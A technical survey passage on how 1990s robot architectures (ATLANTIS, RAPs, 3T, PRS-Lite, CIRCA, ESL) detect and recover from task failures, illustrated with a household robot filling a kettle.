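Gat calls this rule cognizant failure, credits it to Firby's 1989 thesis, and describes it as the fundamental design principle of the ATLANTIS sequencer. Gat argues that it is much easier to write a navigation routine that detects its failures than one that never fails, and that a robot can try something else once it detects a failure, so several unreliable routines can work reliably together.

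Some illustrative arithmetic shows how much depends on the detection. Suppose a robot has three ways of filling a kettle, and each fails three times in ten, independently of the others. If the robot detects every failure and moves on to the next method, all three fail in only 0.3³, or 2.7%, of errands. Now suppose it detects only nine failures in ten. After 3% of first attempts, the robot mistakes an unfilled kettle for a full one and never tries the other methods. If p is the chance that a method fails and d is the chance that the robot detects the failure, then with an unlimited supply of methods the share of errands that end in an undetected failure is

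p(1 − d) / (1 − pd),

which is about 4% here. Three methods already come close to that figure, and a tenth would not improve it. Better detection would. The methods also have to fail for different reasons, or the later ones add little.

In ATLANTIS, the skill layer had to report its own success and failure partly because the designers wrote the skills first, then the sequencer's procedures, and finally the planner's computations. The sequencer tracked a skill's progress by reading values that the skill layer supplied for that purpose, so it could detect only failures that affected one of those values. In a later chapter, Gat lists cognizant failure among the requirements for every algorithm in the skill layer and cites a 1990 paper by Fabrice Noreils on error recovery in mobile robots.

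The same list also requires a skill's stored state to expire after a fixed time, except in filters that smooth sensor readings. A skill needs some memory to track its progress, because detecting that the robot is stuck means comparing the present with a moment ago. If that memory is wrong, the skill will misjudge its progress, and expiry limits how long the robot acts on the error.

In a typical test of ATLANTIS, a prototype Mars rover called Robbie covered about forty metres at two metres a minute, with no advance knowledge of the terrain. A simulated Robbie, with far noisier vision than the real one, ran for more than twenty hours in all, collecting rocks and photographing simulated Martians. In one run, an obstacle that the vision system had missed blocked the route, and the robot detoured without involving the task planner.

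This is good evidence that the lower layers can deal with blocked routes by themselves, but weaker evidence for cognizant failure in general, because a blocked route is fairly easy to detect. The simulator did not realistically model manipulation or refuelling, so collecting a rock was a step the program simply executed. The long runs therefore did not test whether a skill could detect a bad grasp.

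### Alfred at the 1993 contest

Alfred, the robot with the two-metre limit on wall following, was a cylinder a foot across with twelve sonars. Its wall-following skill steered by a sonar on its side, which gave a reading that was much too long if the robot turned too far towards a smooth wall. A simple controller would then turn the robot further towards the wall to close the apparent gap, and the robot would eventually hit the wall unless a safety routine stopped it.

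While rejecting such readings, Alfred's skill steered towards the heading recorded with the last valid reading. An open door also produced a long reading, and a single reading was not enough to tell the two cases apart. The two-metre limit gave the robot room to pass most doorways before it stopped. When the memory of the wall expired, the skill had also detected its own failure. The limit was a distance, whereas Gat's rule requires a time, but a robot standing still will not drive into a wall even if its memory of the wall is wrong.

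Alfred's skill layer had to respond to collisions as well as detect them. It detected them by monitoring the current in the robot's motors, but by the time the current rose, the drive was already under considerable mechanical stress. Stopping would have made things worse, because the motor controller would have kept up the stress by working to hold the speed at zero, so the robot had to back away quickly. Gat would ideally have put this response in the sequencer but put it in the skill layer for speed, and offers it as an example of how practical needs blur the boundaries between layers.

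Alfred entered two events in the contest, which was run by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In "escape from the office", a robot had to find its way out of a furnished room with three doors, only one of which would open, and then cross an area full of boxes. In "deliver the coffee", it had to work out its position in a maze from a map, find a coffeepot and deliver it. By Gat's account, Alfred came second in the escape event and was the only robot to complete the coffee event. Alfred had no sensor that could detect a coffeepot, so someone had to tell it when it was near one.

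One person wrote the contest code in three days, which suggests that the design made robots easy to program. Two events provide little evidence of how reliably Alfred detected its failures, but the program shows that the sequencer did some of the checking. To leave the office, the sequencer pointed Alfred at one door and switched on a skill that held the heading while avoiding obstacles. That skill could keep running indefinitely against a closed door, so the sequencer set a time limit and tried the next door when it expired.

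In the maze, the skill for finding a wall reliably left Alfred facing the nearest object, which might be a box. The skill had no failure to detect, because it had done what its programmer designed it to do and only the sequencer's procedure required the object to be a wall. The sequencer therefore had the robot try to follow the object for two metres before counting it as a wall.

### Actions without a natural end

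The ATLANTIS sequencer worked much like Firby's original RAP interpreter, except that it started and stopped continuous processes instead of waiting for each action to finish. Firby adopts a similar view in the 1993 note, arguing that low-level control is easier to understand as processes running side by side, and that a real robot can do more than one thing at a time.

This makes success harder to recognise, because a process such as following a wall can continue indefinitely, unlike a discrete action. Firby and Swain had discussed the problem in 1991, using the example of a robot moving down a hallway. The task might be finished when the robot has travelled a certain distance, reached the end of the hall, or passed three doorways. The same skills move the robot in each case, so the programmer has to add another process to detect the relevant ending. The same difficulty arises with the different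 grips on a cup.

The robot also needs a way to recognise that a task will never finish. Firby and Swain describe a robot told to go ten feet down a hallway that is only five feet long. Its obstacle avoidance stops it safely at the far wall, and every skill is working properly. But the process that measures distance never registers the full ten feet, so the robot will stand there forever. They propose another process that signals when the robot has not moved for ten seconds. This check would miss a robot that shuffles back and forth in front of the wall, so detecting that failure would require a process that measures progress.

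The skills don't need information about the task's purpose. Firby's *An Architecture for A Synthetic Vacuum Cleaner* gives the example of a skill that signals when the robot can't move forward. If the robot is crossing a room, the signal means an obstacle has stopped it, but if its task is to go to the end of a hallway, the same signal means it has arrived. The sequencer can distinguish these cases because it has a record of the task for which it turned on the skill.

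### Closed skill groups

In the 1993 note, these processes form a skill group, a set of skills and signals that together achieve one goal. For example, a robot can follow a colour by combining a skill that tracks the colour with one that moves the robot in a given direction while avoiding obstacles. A group need not achieve its goal in every circumstance, since the sequencer can choose when to use it. But the group must meet three further requirements before the sequencer can rely on it.

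A group of skills must signal when it has achieved its goal, then keep the goal true until the sequencer has had time to activate the next group. It must also signal when it is stuck, moving away from its goal, or failing in a way that may be dangerous. Firby calls a group "closed" if it covers both success and failure in this way, so the sequencer can start it and be sure of receiving one signal or the other.

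Firby considers the second requirement the hardest to get right. Suppose the household robot has a skill group for filling the kettle, which opens the tap and signals when the water reaches the mark. If the group leaves the tap running until the sequencer responds, the kettle overflows even though the group correctly reported success. The group has to close the tap itself and hold the kettle upright while it waits. The interface in the note gave limited help with this because one group could not automatically hand over to another. Firby lists this among the reservations at the end, and suggests that such a handover would let the robot switch to a safe holding action while the sequencer chose the next step.

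The skills must meet the third requirement because they run much faster than the sequencer, which can supervise them only loosely. A skill is also often the best detector of when it isn't working properly. On the kettle errand, the filling group could monitor the force on the robot's wrist and signal a lack of progress if the kettle gets no heavier within a few seconds of the tap opening. That would detect the slipped handle at the tap, before a false entry that the kettle was full reached memory.

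Firby admits that defining a useful set of closed groups is "currently a black art". A group often achieves its goal through several skills interacting with each other and with the surroundings, so the programmer can't identify the possible failures by examining any one skill. Most actions a programmer would define for the RAP system fall back on a time limit, which Firby describes as the crudest way to guarantee that the group is closed. In one example, the robot looks for a barcode tag on the wall, and if no skill reports the tag's location in time, the action ends with the result "tag not found".

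A time limit guarantees a signal, but the signal may be uninformative or late. If filling the kettle normally takes forty seconds and the limit is sixty, the limit catches a dry tap but does not show whether the handle slipped or the mains are off. It also comes too late to prevent an overflow at forty-five seconds. Closure does not guarantee that a report of success is true, either. A closed skill group may signal success when the robot has picked up orange juice instead of apple juice.

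### Events and waiting

The signals reach the sequencer as events. An event is a condition that the skill layer detects at the sequencer's request, such as the water reaching the mark. The sequencer can respond to events only at certain points in its cycle, so the skill layer stores them until the sequencer collects them, along with any requested sensor values from the moment each event occurred. A slow sequencer can therefore respond to a brief event, such as a bump that lasted a tenth of a second, although the response may come late.

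To use an event, the programmer adds a wait-for clause to a task. The interpreter switches on the skills, then pauses that task until the event arrives, and meanwhile continues with other tasks. The clause also specifies whether the event counts as success or failure, and can attach a more specific result for the tasks above. If an action has several wait-for clauses, the first event to arrive ends it. For filling the kettle, a programmer might write:

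| What happens | Counts as | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the water reaches the mark | success | full |
| the kettle gets no heavier for five seconds | failure | no flow |
| water reaches the rim | failure | too full |
| sixty seconds pass | failure | out of time |

When the action ends, the interpreter disables all the action's events but leaves its skills running unless the programmer has listed them for switching off. The gripper therefore continues to hold the kettle, which helps keep the goal true, but the event that would have reported a drop is disabled. If the kettle then falls, the sequencer receives no signal unless another task is monitoring the grip. The programmer must therefore provide separately for keeping the goal true and for detecting when it no longer is.

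Pausing one task while others continue creates a new kind of failure. While the kettle fills, the interpreter may start carrying cups, which needs the same gripper. By default, the task with the higher priority wins and the other fails with the result "conflict". If the two have equal priority, the later one fails. Firby warns that programmers usually leave tasks unordered because the order doesn't matter, which doesn't mean the robot can do them at once. The 1993 version therefore runs unordered tasks one after another unless the programmer marks them as concurrent. The "conflict" result also helps a monitor distinguish a task that lost the gripper to another task from one that failed because the tap is broken.

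### Memory rules

In the 1993 version, a programmer can attach a memory rule to any task. The rule runs just before the task starts, just after it finishes, or when an event occurs during it. It can change memory differently for a success and for each kind of failure.

In one of Firby's examples, a robot approaches a barcode tag. When the task starts, a rule deletes the memory entries recording that the robot is at a tag or a doorway, because the robot is about to move. Another rule adds an entry that the robot is at the new tag only if the task succeeds. If the robot gets stuck halfway, memory contains neither the old position nor the new one. This is better than a false position, because a success test that depends on the robot's position will fail, and the robot will have to try again or find out where it is.

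A similar pair of rules for the kettle would delete any entry about the water level before filling and add "the kettle is full" only after the water had reached the mark. If the task ended with "no flow", a rule could delete the entry that the tap has water, and the interpreter would then go straight to the jug. But "no flow" doesn't identify the cause. If the handle had slipped, the rule would have deleted a true entry, and the robot wouldn't return to the working tap until something restored that entry.

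Firby was not satisfied with this arrangement either. He writes in the reservations that this model for updating memory is incorrect because another process should do the updating. The note also lets a method change memory directly in the middle of a task, but in a footnote he doubts that this is a good idea and advises readers against it.

### Events that no task expects

Firby's system misses unexpected changes that don't affect a task under way, because the skill layer reports only the events that tasks have enabled. Suppose a moisture sensor sits beside the socket under the dripping tap. Filling the kettle and placing it on the base don't depend on that sensor, so neither task enables an event from it. The water may reach the socket and change the sensor's reading, but the skill layer sends nothing to the sequencer, and no memory rule runs.

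A programmer could add a task that only waits for the moisture event, and a rule that records a wet socket. The 1993 version supports such standing monitors and exempts them from the limit on futile attempts so that they can keep running. Firby calls this arrangement a hack and is undecided about whether to allow memory rules that need no task.

Firby attributes the problem to the lack of the separate "understanding" process, and doesn't regard it as a real shortcoming of the RAP system. In the kitchen, such a process might connect the wet counter to the tap the robot had just closed, and conclude that the tap leaks. Firby expected building it to be a big job, and memory rules were the stopgap. They can interpret an event only in the context of their own task.

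The RAP system seems partly responsible for the shortcoming. Even a very good understanding process could use only the sensor data that reached it, and in this interface data reaches the sequencer only when a task requests it. The process would therefore need its own access to the sensors, or its own way to enable events and send queries.

### Whether failure is a special kind of outcome

Gat later developed the code behind Alfred's sequencer into a programming language, ESL, which was designed to treat one result of an action as normal and every other result as a failure. Its constructs for recovering from failures build on this distinction. Gat writes that RAPs and PRS, by contrast, treat all outcomes alike. In Gat's view, RAPs and PRS are more limited languages, which makes them suitable for representing plans that a planner can work with, while ESL, built on an ordinary programming language,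 is more convenient and easier to extend but harder to analyse.

These reasons concern the languages as a whole more than how they treat outcomes. A stronger reason for marking failures follows from cognizant failure. A programmer can't list everything that may go wrong, but can write a recovery for "anything other than the normal result". The best argument against having skills mark failures is that a robot that can't move forward may have succeeded. If its task is to reach the end of a hallway, a skill that labels the blocked path as a failure gives the wrong answer.

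The systems differ less than Gat's contrast implies. In Firby's 1993 note, every wait-for clause labels its event as success or failure, and the tasks above receive that label. RAPs leave the skill's signal itself unlabelled, so two tasks can label the same signal differently. In *A Procedural Knowledge Approach to Task-level Control*, Myers also contradicts Gat about PRS, writing that goals in the original PRS either succeeded or failed and that this outcome affected what the system did next.

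Myers considers a division into success and failure unsuitable for continuous processes and replaces it with degrees of satisfaction in PRS-Lite, a smaller system for the robot Flakey. Flakey had a skill for turning towards a given heading, and each task that used it could set how closely Flakey had to face that heading before the task moved on. Myers writes that the extended RAP system had also stopped relying on success and failure. This claim is hard to reconcile with the 1993 note, although Myers cites a later paper by Firby.

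Suppose the water pressure drops and the tap stops running when the kettle is half full. That is plenty of water for one cup of tea, but the robot needs a full kettle to fill a large hot-water bottle.

With a fixed normal result of "full", the robot correctly treats a half-filled kettle as a failure when filling the hot-water bottle, and fetches the jug. It does the same for the cup of tea, which wastes time but causes no harm. Redefining the normal result as "at least half full" would save that time, but the robot would then bring half the water needed for the bottle and report success. It would be better for each task to pass the amount it needs to the filling skill, so that the normal result varies with the request.

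Under the RAP scheme, the filling group signals that the flow has stopped and includes the water level. The tea task counts this as success if the level is high enough, and the bottle task counts it as failure. Both respond correctly, provided that their programmers thought of a tap that runs dry halfway. If the programmer of the bottle task waited only for a full kettle, the sequencer does not monitor for the stopped flow, and the robot stands at the dry tap until the time limit ends the task as a failure. In practice, the time limit gives RAPs the default that ESL has from the start, but the failure comes later and with less information.

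In PRS-Lite, the tea task would set a low threshold for the water and the bottle task a high one. Thresholds suit a quantity like water, which varies by degree, but if the water never reaches the threshold, something else has to interrupt the waiting task. PRS-Lite had no built-in category of failure, so Myers's own navigation program adds one. When a lower-level routine runs into difficulty, it sets a variable called "failed-execution", and a separate monitoring process then stops the robot from following its path so that the program can plan a new one.

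The kettle example therefore supports combining the two approaches. The skill should report the water level without classifying it as success or failure, because only the task determines how much water is enough. But the sequencer should treat any report as a failure unless the task explicitly accepts it, because programmers will overlook some outcomes, and a robot that fetches the jug unnecessarily does less harm than one that carries on with too little water.

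## How 3T divided failures among its three layers, 1995–1997

3T placed Firby's packages between a skill layer and a planner, so its designers had to decide how to handle a failure that no package could repair. In the 1997 journal version of their paper, Bonasso and colleagues assign failures to layers according to what varies. The skills handle variation in the surroundings, the sequencer handles variation in routine activity, and the planner handles variation in time and resources. On the kettle errand, a skill would keep the kettle level while the arm moved, the sequencer would switch to the jug if the tap was dry, and the planner would give up on the tea if the guests had to leave in two minutes.

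### One task, from plan to confirmation

The space-station robot's plan starts with a move to a site where it will unload a repaired camera. 3T's planner, called AP for "Adversarial Planner", represents this move by the fact it should make true, that the robot is at the camera site. The task then passes through the layers as follows:

1. AP looks in the sequencer's library for a package whose success test contains that fact, and puts the package on the sequencer's agenda.
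2. The interpreter breaks the package down into smaller ones until it reaches skills. It switches on the skills that fly the robot to the site, along with an event monitor.
3. The event monitor compares the position of the end of the docking arm with the position of the site, and signals when the two are close enough.
4. The signal triggers a memory rule, which adds "the robot is at the camera site" to RAP memory.
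5. The package's success test is now true, so the package ends.
6. AP marks the move as complete and starts the next task, attaching the robot to the site.

Matching facts in this way catches one kind of programming error before the robot moves. If no package has a success test containing the fact that a planned step should achieve, the programmer finds out when defining the step.

However, AP and the sequencer rely on the same memory entry. All three layers take part in confirming the move, but only the event monitor measures anything. If it signals too early, the success test passes and AP marks the move as complete, because neither has any other evidence of where the robot is. The mistake would probably show up at the next step, when the robot tried to attach itself to a site it hadn't reached.

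### What each layer takes on trust

AP's execution monitor relies on RAP memory to determine which tasks are complete, which arms and cameras are working, what time it is, and whether the preconditions of the coming steps hold. Like PLANEX, it checks between steps rather than during them.

The sequencer relies on events, so much can depend on the exact wording of each one. In *An Intelligent Agent Architecture In Which to Pursue Robot Learning*, Bonasso and Kortenkamp (1994) describe a package for moving an arm from a ground station. The package first waits for an event reporting that the arm has started to move, then for another reporting that it has stopped. Waiting for the start makes sense because commands take time to reach the arm, and an arm that has not yet received its command is also standing still. When the arm stops, a memory rule deletes its old position and records the requested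 one. If the second event detects only that the arm has stopped, as their description suggests, an arm that jams halfway will be recorded as having reached the requested position. Comparing the joint angles with the target would prevent this.

Their package for repairing an antenna checks its results more thoroughly. Its success test requires the antenna to be in place, switched on and working. Two of the seven steps in its method use a camera to examine the antenna, first after the arm turns it and again after the arm puts it down. The camera can show that the arm's report is wrong, as the scale can in the kettle example. But the interpreter doesn't require such checks. It accepts a package with no success test, runs it once and then treats it as successful.

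3T's sequencer could also bypass its memory by using queries, which look like memory requests inside a package but go to the skill layer and read the device. Bonasso, Kortenkamp and Whitney (1997), in *Using a Robot Control Architecture to Automate Space Shuttle Operations*, describe a package that sets a switch on the control panel of the shuttle's robot arm. The package's success test uses a query to read the switch's actual position, so an old or false memory entry can't make it pass. On the kettle errand, a query could check whether the heater is on by reading the current through the base, but a test of the water level in a metal kettle would still rely on memory.

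The skills, in turn, relied on sensor readings, and programmers had to decide which readings justified which facts. *Issues on building software for hardware agents* (Hexmoor and Kortenkamp, 1995) reports that there was no principled method for turning the skill layer's perceptions into symbols that a planner could use. Each event and memory rule in 3T therefore depended on a separate judgement by its programmer, and the planner could not distinguish careful judgements from careless ones.

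### Four criteria for placing a function

Bonasso and colleagues offer four criteria for deciding which layer should perform a function. They call the criteria preliminary and base them on their own projects.

The first consideration in assigning work to a layer was time. The skill layer had a cycle time on the order of milliseconds, the sequencer tenths of a second, and the planner seconds to tens of seconds. If a tap running at six litres a minute has just filled a kettle to the rim, a response after three tenths of a second spills about 30 millilitres, and a response after ten seconds spills a litre. Anything that must run in a tight loop should therefore be a skill. Slow work, such as planning a path, should stay out of the skill layer because it would delay the skills that depend on its answer. The millisecond cycle time was not guaranteed, because 3T could request that a skill run at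 a certain rate but couldn't enforce it. CIRCA, a system of the same period, was built around guaranteed response times.

The amount of data matters too. Skills can exchange camera images and sonar readings directly in memory, whereas the link between the skill layer and the sequencer carries mainly commands to switch skills on or off and event signals. If part of a package needs a whole image, the programmer should write that part as a skill and send only the result to the sequencer. For example, a skill would process the image of the kettle and report "lid open".

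The third criterion, task requirements, concerns what each layer already does well. The sequencer can already choose among methods, so a skill that branches for many contingencies may work better as several small skills and a package that chooses among them. Similarly, a package that starts to search ahead or allocate resources may belong in the planner.

The last criterion is how easily people can change the function. Changing a skill often meant recompiling the skill layer's software and shutting down the whole system, but programmers could edit packages and planning steps while the robot was running. A routine that an operator might need to modify during a mission therefore belongs in one of the upper layers.

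These criteria can conflict. The check for overflow has to be a skill because it must run fast, but the kettle's owner may want to change the level that counts as full. Making that level a parameter resolves the conflict, as with the hot-water bottle. None of the four criteria covers whether a check is independent of the action it checks, so all four would allow the routine that turns the tap to decide that the kettle is full.

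The shuttle project provides an example of a check placed in the wrong layer. The researchers used 3T's lower two layers to follow astronauts through tests of the robot arm, without letting the software control anything. In one test, the crew moved hand controllers along several axes, and the skill layer reported to the sequencer after each axis. The crew moved the controllers faster and held them for less time than the official procedure specified. After three axes, the sequencer detected no further progress and stopped with an error, although the crew had completed the test. Bonasso and colleagues concluded that they had put the monitoring in too high a layer, and considered using a single event skill that would follow all the axes and report only at the end or when something went wrong. On a later flight, the crew kept closer to the official procedure, and the system followed the same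 test from start to finish.

### Broken parts on a simulated space station

The space-station robot was first a simulation, in which users could break attachment points, arm joints and grippers while a plan was running. The table shows how 3T divided the work. Bonasso and colleagues write only that "the robot" discovers a broken attachment point. Given how 3T works, this must mean that the skill layer either signalled a failure or did not signal success within a time limit.

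| Fault | Detected by | Repaired by | What the planner changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attachment point doesn't work | skill layer, when the robot tries to attach | sequencer, which picks another point from a list and moves the robot there | adjusts the schedule, and sometimes drops the next move |
| An arm fails | skill layer, while using the arm | sequencer, which uses the other arm | gives later tasks to different arms |
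| A more drastic failure occurs at one site | lower layers, during the task | no layer | abandons all tasks at that site |
| Faults accumulate | lower layers one at a time; the planner judges their total effect | no layer | abandons the plan and sends the robot back to its dock |

When the attachment point was broken, the sequencer fully handled the failure by attaching the robot at another point, and the planner could have ignored the change. But in some cases the new point also gave good access to the next item on the list, so the planner could leave out the next move. To do so, it needed to know the robot's location, not only that the task had succeeded, because attaching succeeds in the same way at either point.

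3T handles a failed arm differently because its planner, AP, only recommends which arm to use. In the antenna package, the interpreter tries the method with each available arm, and tries each method twice before it gives up. This takes some time but requires no search. AP then gives later tasks to an arm that works, so the interpreter doesn't have to retry the failed arm at every site.

The robot had to travel to the broken attachment point before anything in 3T could detect the fault. AP was meant to catch failures earlier when it could. Elsaesser and Slack (1994), in *Integrating Deliberative Planning in a Robot Architecture*, explain that whenever an observed fact changes, AP's execution monitor rechecks the preconditions of later steps to predict failures before they happen. This is plan monitoring, as with PLANEX's kernels, and it likewise depends on the stored model. When a distant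 fixture breaks, no entry in memory changes, so AP rechecks nothing. If a camera in the kitchen had recorded that the kettle's base was missing, AP could have changed the plan while the robot was still at the tap.

To change a plan, AP removes the smallest set of steps that depend on the failed one and inserts others that achieve the same subgoal. Elsaesser and Slack argue that most of a plan is usually worth saving. They had not finished connecting AP to the sequencer when they wrote, so they describe a design and report no results.

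A real robot at MITRE, a research organisation, used all three layers to run errands in an office building. When a hallway was blocked, AP, the planner, looked for another route and checked whether the robot could still meet its deadlines. If the detour took too long, the robot abandoned the errand and returned to report failure. A sequencer could have stored a second route to the lift, but only the planner had the schedule needed to decide that the lift was no longer worth reaching.

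### What the demonstrations establish

Several of the longest runs did not use the planner. The robot that looked for coloured shirts at the Johnson Space Center used only the skill layer and the sequencer, though its task was fairly elaborate. After finding the right colour, it approached the person, cropped the face from the camera image and passed it to a neural network for identification. The skill layer could report events such as losing the colour or reaching the person, and the sequencer's packages selected the next action.

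The University of Chicago's robot Chip also had no planning layer. It looked for trash on the floor, picked it up and put it in a bin. Chip tracked each piece by camera while approaching it, which corrected errors in the robot's movement and in its first estimate of the trash's position. Many small errors therefore never became failures for the sequencer to handle. A separate module recorded which parts of the floor Chip had cleaned and which pieces it had seen but not yet picked up. Over many trials, Chip collected hundreds of pieces and ran for several hours "without difficulty".

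These runs are good evidence that a robot can recover from most everyday setbacks without a search. But Bonasso and colleagues don't report how many pieces Chip dropped, or how often it wrongly counted a piece as collected. Both tasks are also forgiving. A missed piece of trash stays on the floor, where the robot may find it later, and no other step depends on it. Heating an empty kettle is a worse mistake, and hours of collecting trash give little indication of how often 3T would have made it.

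The simulated station provides even weaker evidence of failure detection, because users introduced faults of known kinds and the packages had alternatives ready for them. When the researchers moved the system to real hardware, a laboratory with two large arms and part of a station truss, a human supervisor took over some of the recovery. Whenever the hardware failed, the supervisor could restart the skill layer and rerun the current package. Bonasso and colleagues call this ability critical to completing several missions. Cognizant failure does not cover such cases, since a skill that has stopped running can't report it. A time limit may not help either. In the shuttle software, the event skill applied the limit, so if the whole skill layer had crashed, the limit would have stopped working too.

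A programmer also had to repair one failure that none of the layers could. Bonasso and Kortenkamp describe an arm coming back into service in the middle of a day, when the package for selecting an arm timed out. The package was waiting for the system to put the current arm on standby, but no arm was current after a restart, and the system would not accept a standby command until somebody had selected an arm. The programmer worked out the cause and added a method for that state. Bonasso and Kortenkamp suggest that a planner might one day revise packages after such failures, but they had not built this ability.

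The shuttle flight is the most informative trial of monitoring alone, because the astronauts did all the acting and didn't know that the software was following them. The software followed four of the five checkout procedures, although it lost part of one. During that procedure, it wrongly reported every joint of the arm as stalled, because the labels on the data didn't match mission control's and the skills were reading zeros instead of speed measurements. Later in the same test, the data stopped arriving for a while, and the software treated this as a sign that the arm had left the required mode. By the time the data returned and the software could continue, the crew had moved on. On another occasion, it reported that two joints were responding sluggishly, and a separate display confirmed that their speed readings were below what the hand controllers demanded.

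The sequencer could not distinguish the false alarms from the true one, because all of them reached it as ordinary reports from skills. It did recover well. When the crew skipped two checks in the official procedure, the software waited for each to time out and then caught up with the crew. Recovery would have been harder for a robot that replaced a working joint after each false alarm.

Bonasso and colleagues call their insights qualitative. They report no trial comparing the same robot with its checks in different layers, and no count of missed failures. This was normal at the time. Hexmoor and Kortenkamp note that other researchers could not easily reproduce robot experiments, and that some considered it impossible to compare architectures.

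### Consequences and the dripping tap

Bonasso and colleagues concede that the lower two layers reason poorly about consequences, and the design of the packages explains why. The success test and the methods' contexts all concern the present state of the world, and a package does not list the other effects a method might have on the kitchen. Elsaesser and Slack illustrate the general difficulty with a long car journey. A driver who can reason ahead checks the fuel gauge before leaving, while one who only reacts does not discover that fuel is low until the engine starts to sputter.

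3T therefore left consequences to its planner, AP, which was better equipped to handle them than most planners. AP was designed for problems with opponents, so it could identify how a person, or even nature, might undo a condition the plan needed, and add steps to prevent this. For example, if a robot needed a door to stay open during a repair, AP could predict that somebody might close it and add a step for the robot to put up a notice.

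In principle, the same reasoning could apply to the tap that keeps dripping after the robot has closed it. A programmer could describe dripping as an action by nature that sends water into the socket and cuts the power. Because the plan needs power at the kettle's base, AP would find the threat and might add a step to put a bowl under the tap. But AP would add that step only to protect the plan for making tea. If the wet socket gave somebody a shock without cutting the power, no condition of the plan would be undone, so AP would not add a step to prevent it.

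Abstraction adds a further difficulty, because AP's model treats filling the kettle as a single step and leaves out the wear on the tap's washer. AP can reason about consequences, but the details that lead to a worn washer are in the layers below.

A package that waits for the moisture sensor by the socket to trigger could supply the missing detail. The shuttle researchers wrote similar packages that waited for a switch to change before starting to follow a procedure. Once memory recorded that the socket was wet, AP could use that entry if a later step required a dry socket. A planner that takes ten seconds to respond might well be fast enough for a slow drip. But AP reads memory between steps, so it would not read an entry added after the kettle is on and the plan is finished. In that case, the waiting package would have to cut the power itself.

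## Watching conditions during and after an action, 1993–1999

3T evaluated a package's success test before and after running its methods, and its planner read memory between steps. Neither check can protect a maintenance condition, which must stay true over a period, such as the water staying below the rim while a kettle fills. If the kettle overflows and the water settles at exactly full, the success test still passes. A better level sensor would not help, because the kettle is full when the test runs.

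Firby's interpreter could refill a kettle that somebody had emptied, but closing the tap after an overflow does not remove the water from the floor. To prevent the overflow, a monitor has to detect an earlier state, such as water at the full mark with the tap still open, and respond before the water spills. It must also keep running for as long as the danger lasts, which may be long after the action has ended.

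### CIRCA and the timing rule

Musliner (1993) worked on timing in *CIRCA*, the Cooperative Intelligent Real-time Control Architecture, which is for settings such as aircraft and nuclear plants, where a late response may be catastrophic. Musliner requires a controller in these settings to be predictably fast enough to meet its deadlines, not just fast. A database that answers in a few seconds seems quick to a person, but its designers can't tell whether it would meet a stricter deadline unless they have worked out its longest response time.

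CIRCA has a slow AI subsystem, a scheduler, and a real-time subsystem. The AI subsystem plans from a model of the world's possible states and the transitions between them. The robot's actions cause some transitions, outside events cause others, and some happen because time passes. A few transitions lead to failure. For the kettle, "water at the full mark, tap open" becomes "water on the floor" after a delay. The AI subsystem looks for an action that will get the world out of the dangerous state before then, and pairs it with a test: if the water is at the full mark and the tap is open, close the tap. The real-time subsystem runs these test-action pairs in a repeating schedule.

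Sensor readings go out of date, so each pair has to run at a certain frequency, which follows from the worst case. Let T be the shortest time in which the dangerous state can turn into a failure. Let P be the longest time between the start of one test and the start of the next, and C the longest time the robot needs to run the test and complete the action. At worst, the water reaches the full mark just after a test has read the sensor. That test finds nothing wrong, and the next one may start almost P later. The robot then needs up to C to detect the water and close the tap. It is certain to prevent the failure only if

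P + C < T.

Suppose the tap delivers six litres a minute, or 100 millilitres a second, and the kettle has room for 400 millilitres between the full mark and the rim. The kettle then takes at least four seconds to overflow after the water reaches the mark. If testing and closing the tap take two seconds, the time between tests, P, must be less than 4 − 2 = 2 seconds. With tests every three seconds, the robot closes the tap in time whenever a test starts within two seconds after the water reaches the mark. If the water reaches the mark at a random point between tests, the kettle overflows on about one errand in three.

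### What the guarantee assumes

Musliner says CIRCA keeps the robot safe only "in the world as modeled", so T has to be the shortest time to failure that can occur. If the water pressure rises and the tap delivers eight litres a minute, the water reaches the rim in three seconds. A robot that tests every 1.9 seconds and takes two seconds to respond may not finish closing the tap until 3.9 seconds, by which time about 120 millilitres will have spilled onto the counter. C also has to be a true maximum, for both the computer and the arm. Musliner's tests showed that Unix, an ordinary operating system, made the timing of a test-action pair unpredictable.

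The guarantee also depends on the action working. If the gripper slips on the handle, the tap stays open even if the robot acts in time. Marcel Schoppers had avoided such assumptions in his Universal Plans, which specify a reaction for every state of the world, including states that should be impossible. Musliner objects that a system can't guarantee anything about its performance without assumptions about its actions and surroundings. Both points seem right, and a robot can combine the approaches by treating a tap that is still open after the closing action as another dangerous state with its own deadline. The dripping tap is a more serious problem for the guarantee, because CIRCA won't schedule a test for it if the model contains no transition from a closed tap to a wet socket.

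Test-action pairs can also delay one another, because they run one at a time on a single processor. If the robot has another pair that may take two and a half seconds, for example to move a cup away from the edge of the counter, the test of the water level may start too late. CIRCA builds the whole schedule in advance, so it can detect such a conflict before the robot acts and change the plan. Musliner's main experiment used a simulated robot arm that packed parts from a conveyor belt into a box while also responding to emergency alerts. If parts arrived too quickly to pack carefully, the system could stack them temporarily on a table. With the kettle, the robot could open the tap only halfway. At three litres a minute the overflow takes eight seconds, so the tests can be almost six seconds apart.

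By this standard, Musliner judges the sequencers of the time inadequate. PRS could guarantee to notice every event within a fixed time, but new events could keep interrupting its response and delay it for arbitrarily long. Firby's packages could not be interrupted, and the work inside them had no upper limit. Reid Simmons's Task Control Architecture let a programmer attach monitors to a plan. Some monitors tested a condition at intervals, while others waited for a signal. But every message passed through one central module, which might be busy for an unpredictable time.

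CIRCA's schedule repeats until another one replaces it, so the AI subsystem can take as long as it needs to plan the next stage. PLANEX had nothing comparable to run while STRIPS searched for a new plan. The repetition would also help with the unattended heater. If the model includes a transition from "heater on, nobody in the kitchen" to a kettle that has boiled dry, the robot has to keep testing for the first state as long as it is possible, even after the tea errand has succeeded.

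### Monitors and repairs in ESL

Gat's language ESL follows the rule of cognizant failure and gives programmers convenient ways to attach repairs and monitors to a task, but it does not guarantee response times. The table shows three of its constructs, with examples a programmer might write for the kettle.

| Construct | When it runs | Example for filling the kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery procedure | after a particular kind of failure | if no water flows, grip the handle again and retry, at most twice |
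| Guardian | alongside the main task | if the water nears the rim, stop the filling task |
| Cleanup procedure | when the task fails | close the tap and put the kettle down |

Suppose the gripper slips, and the filling task fails because no water flows. The recovery procedure for that failure grips the handle again and restarts the task. When the two retries run out, the failure passes to the task that asked for a full kettle, which may have its own recovery procedure, such as fetching the jug. The cleanup procedure closes the tap first, so the robot doesn't leave it half open while fetching the jug.

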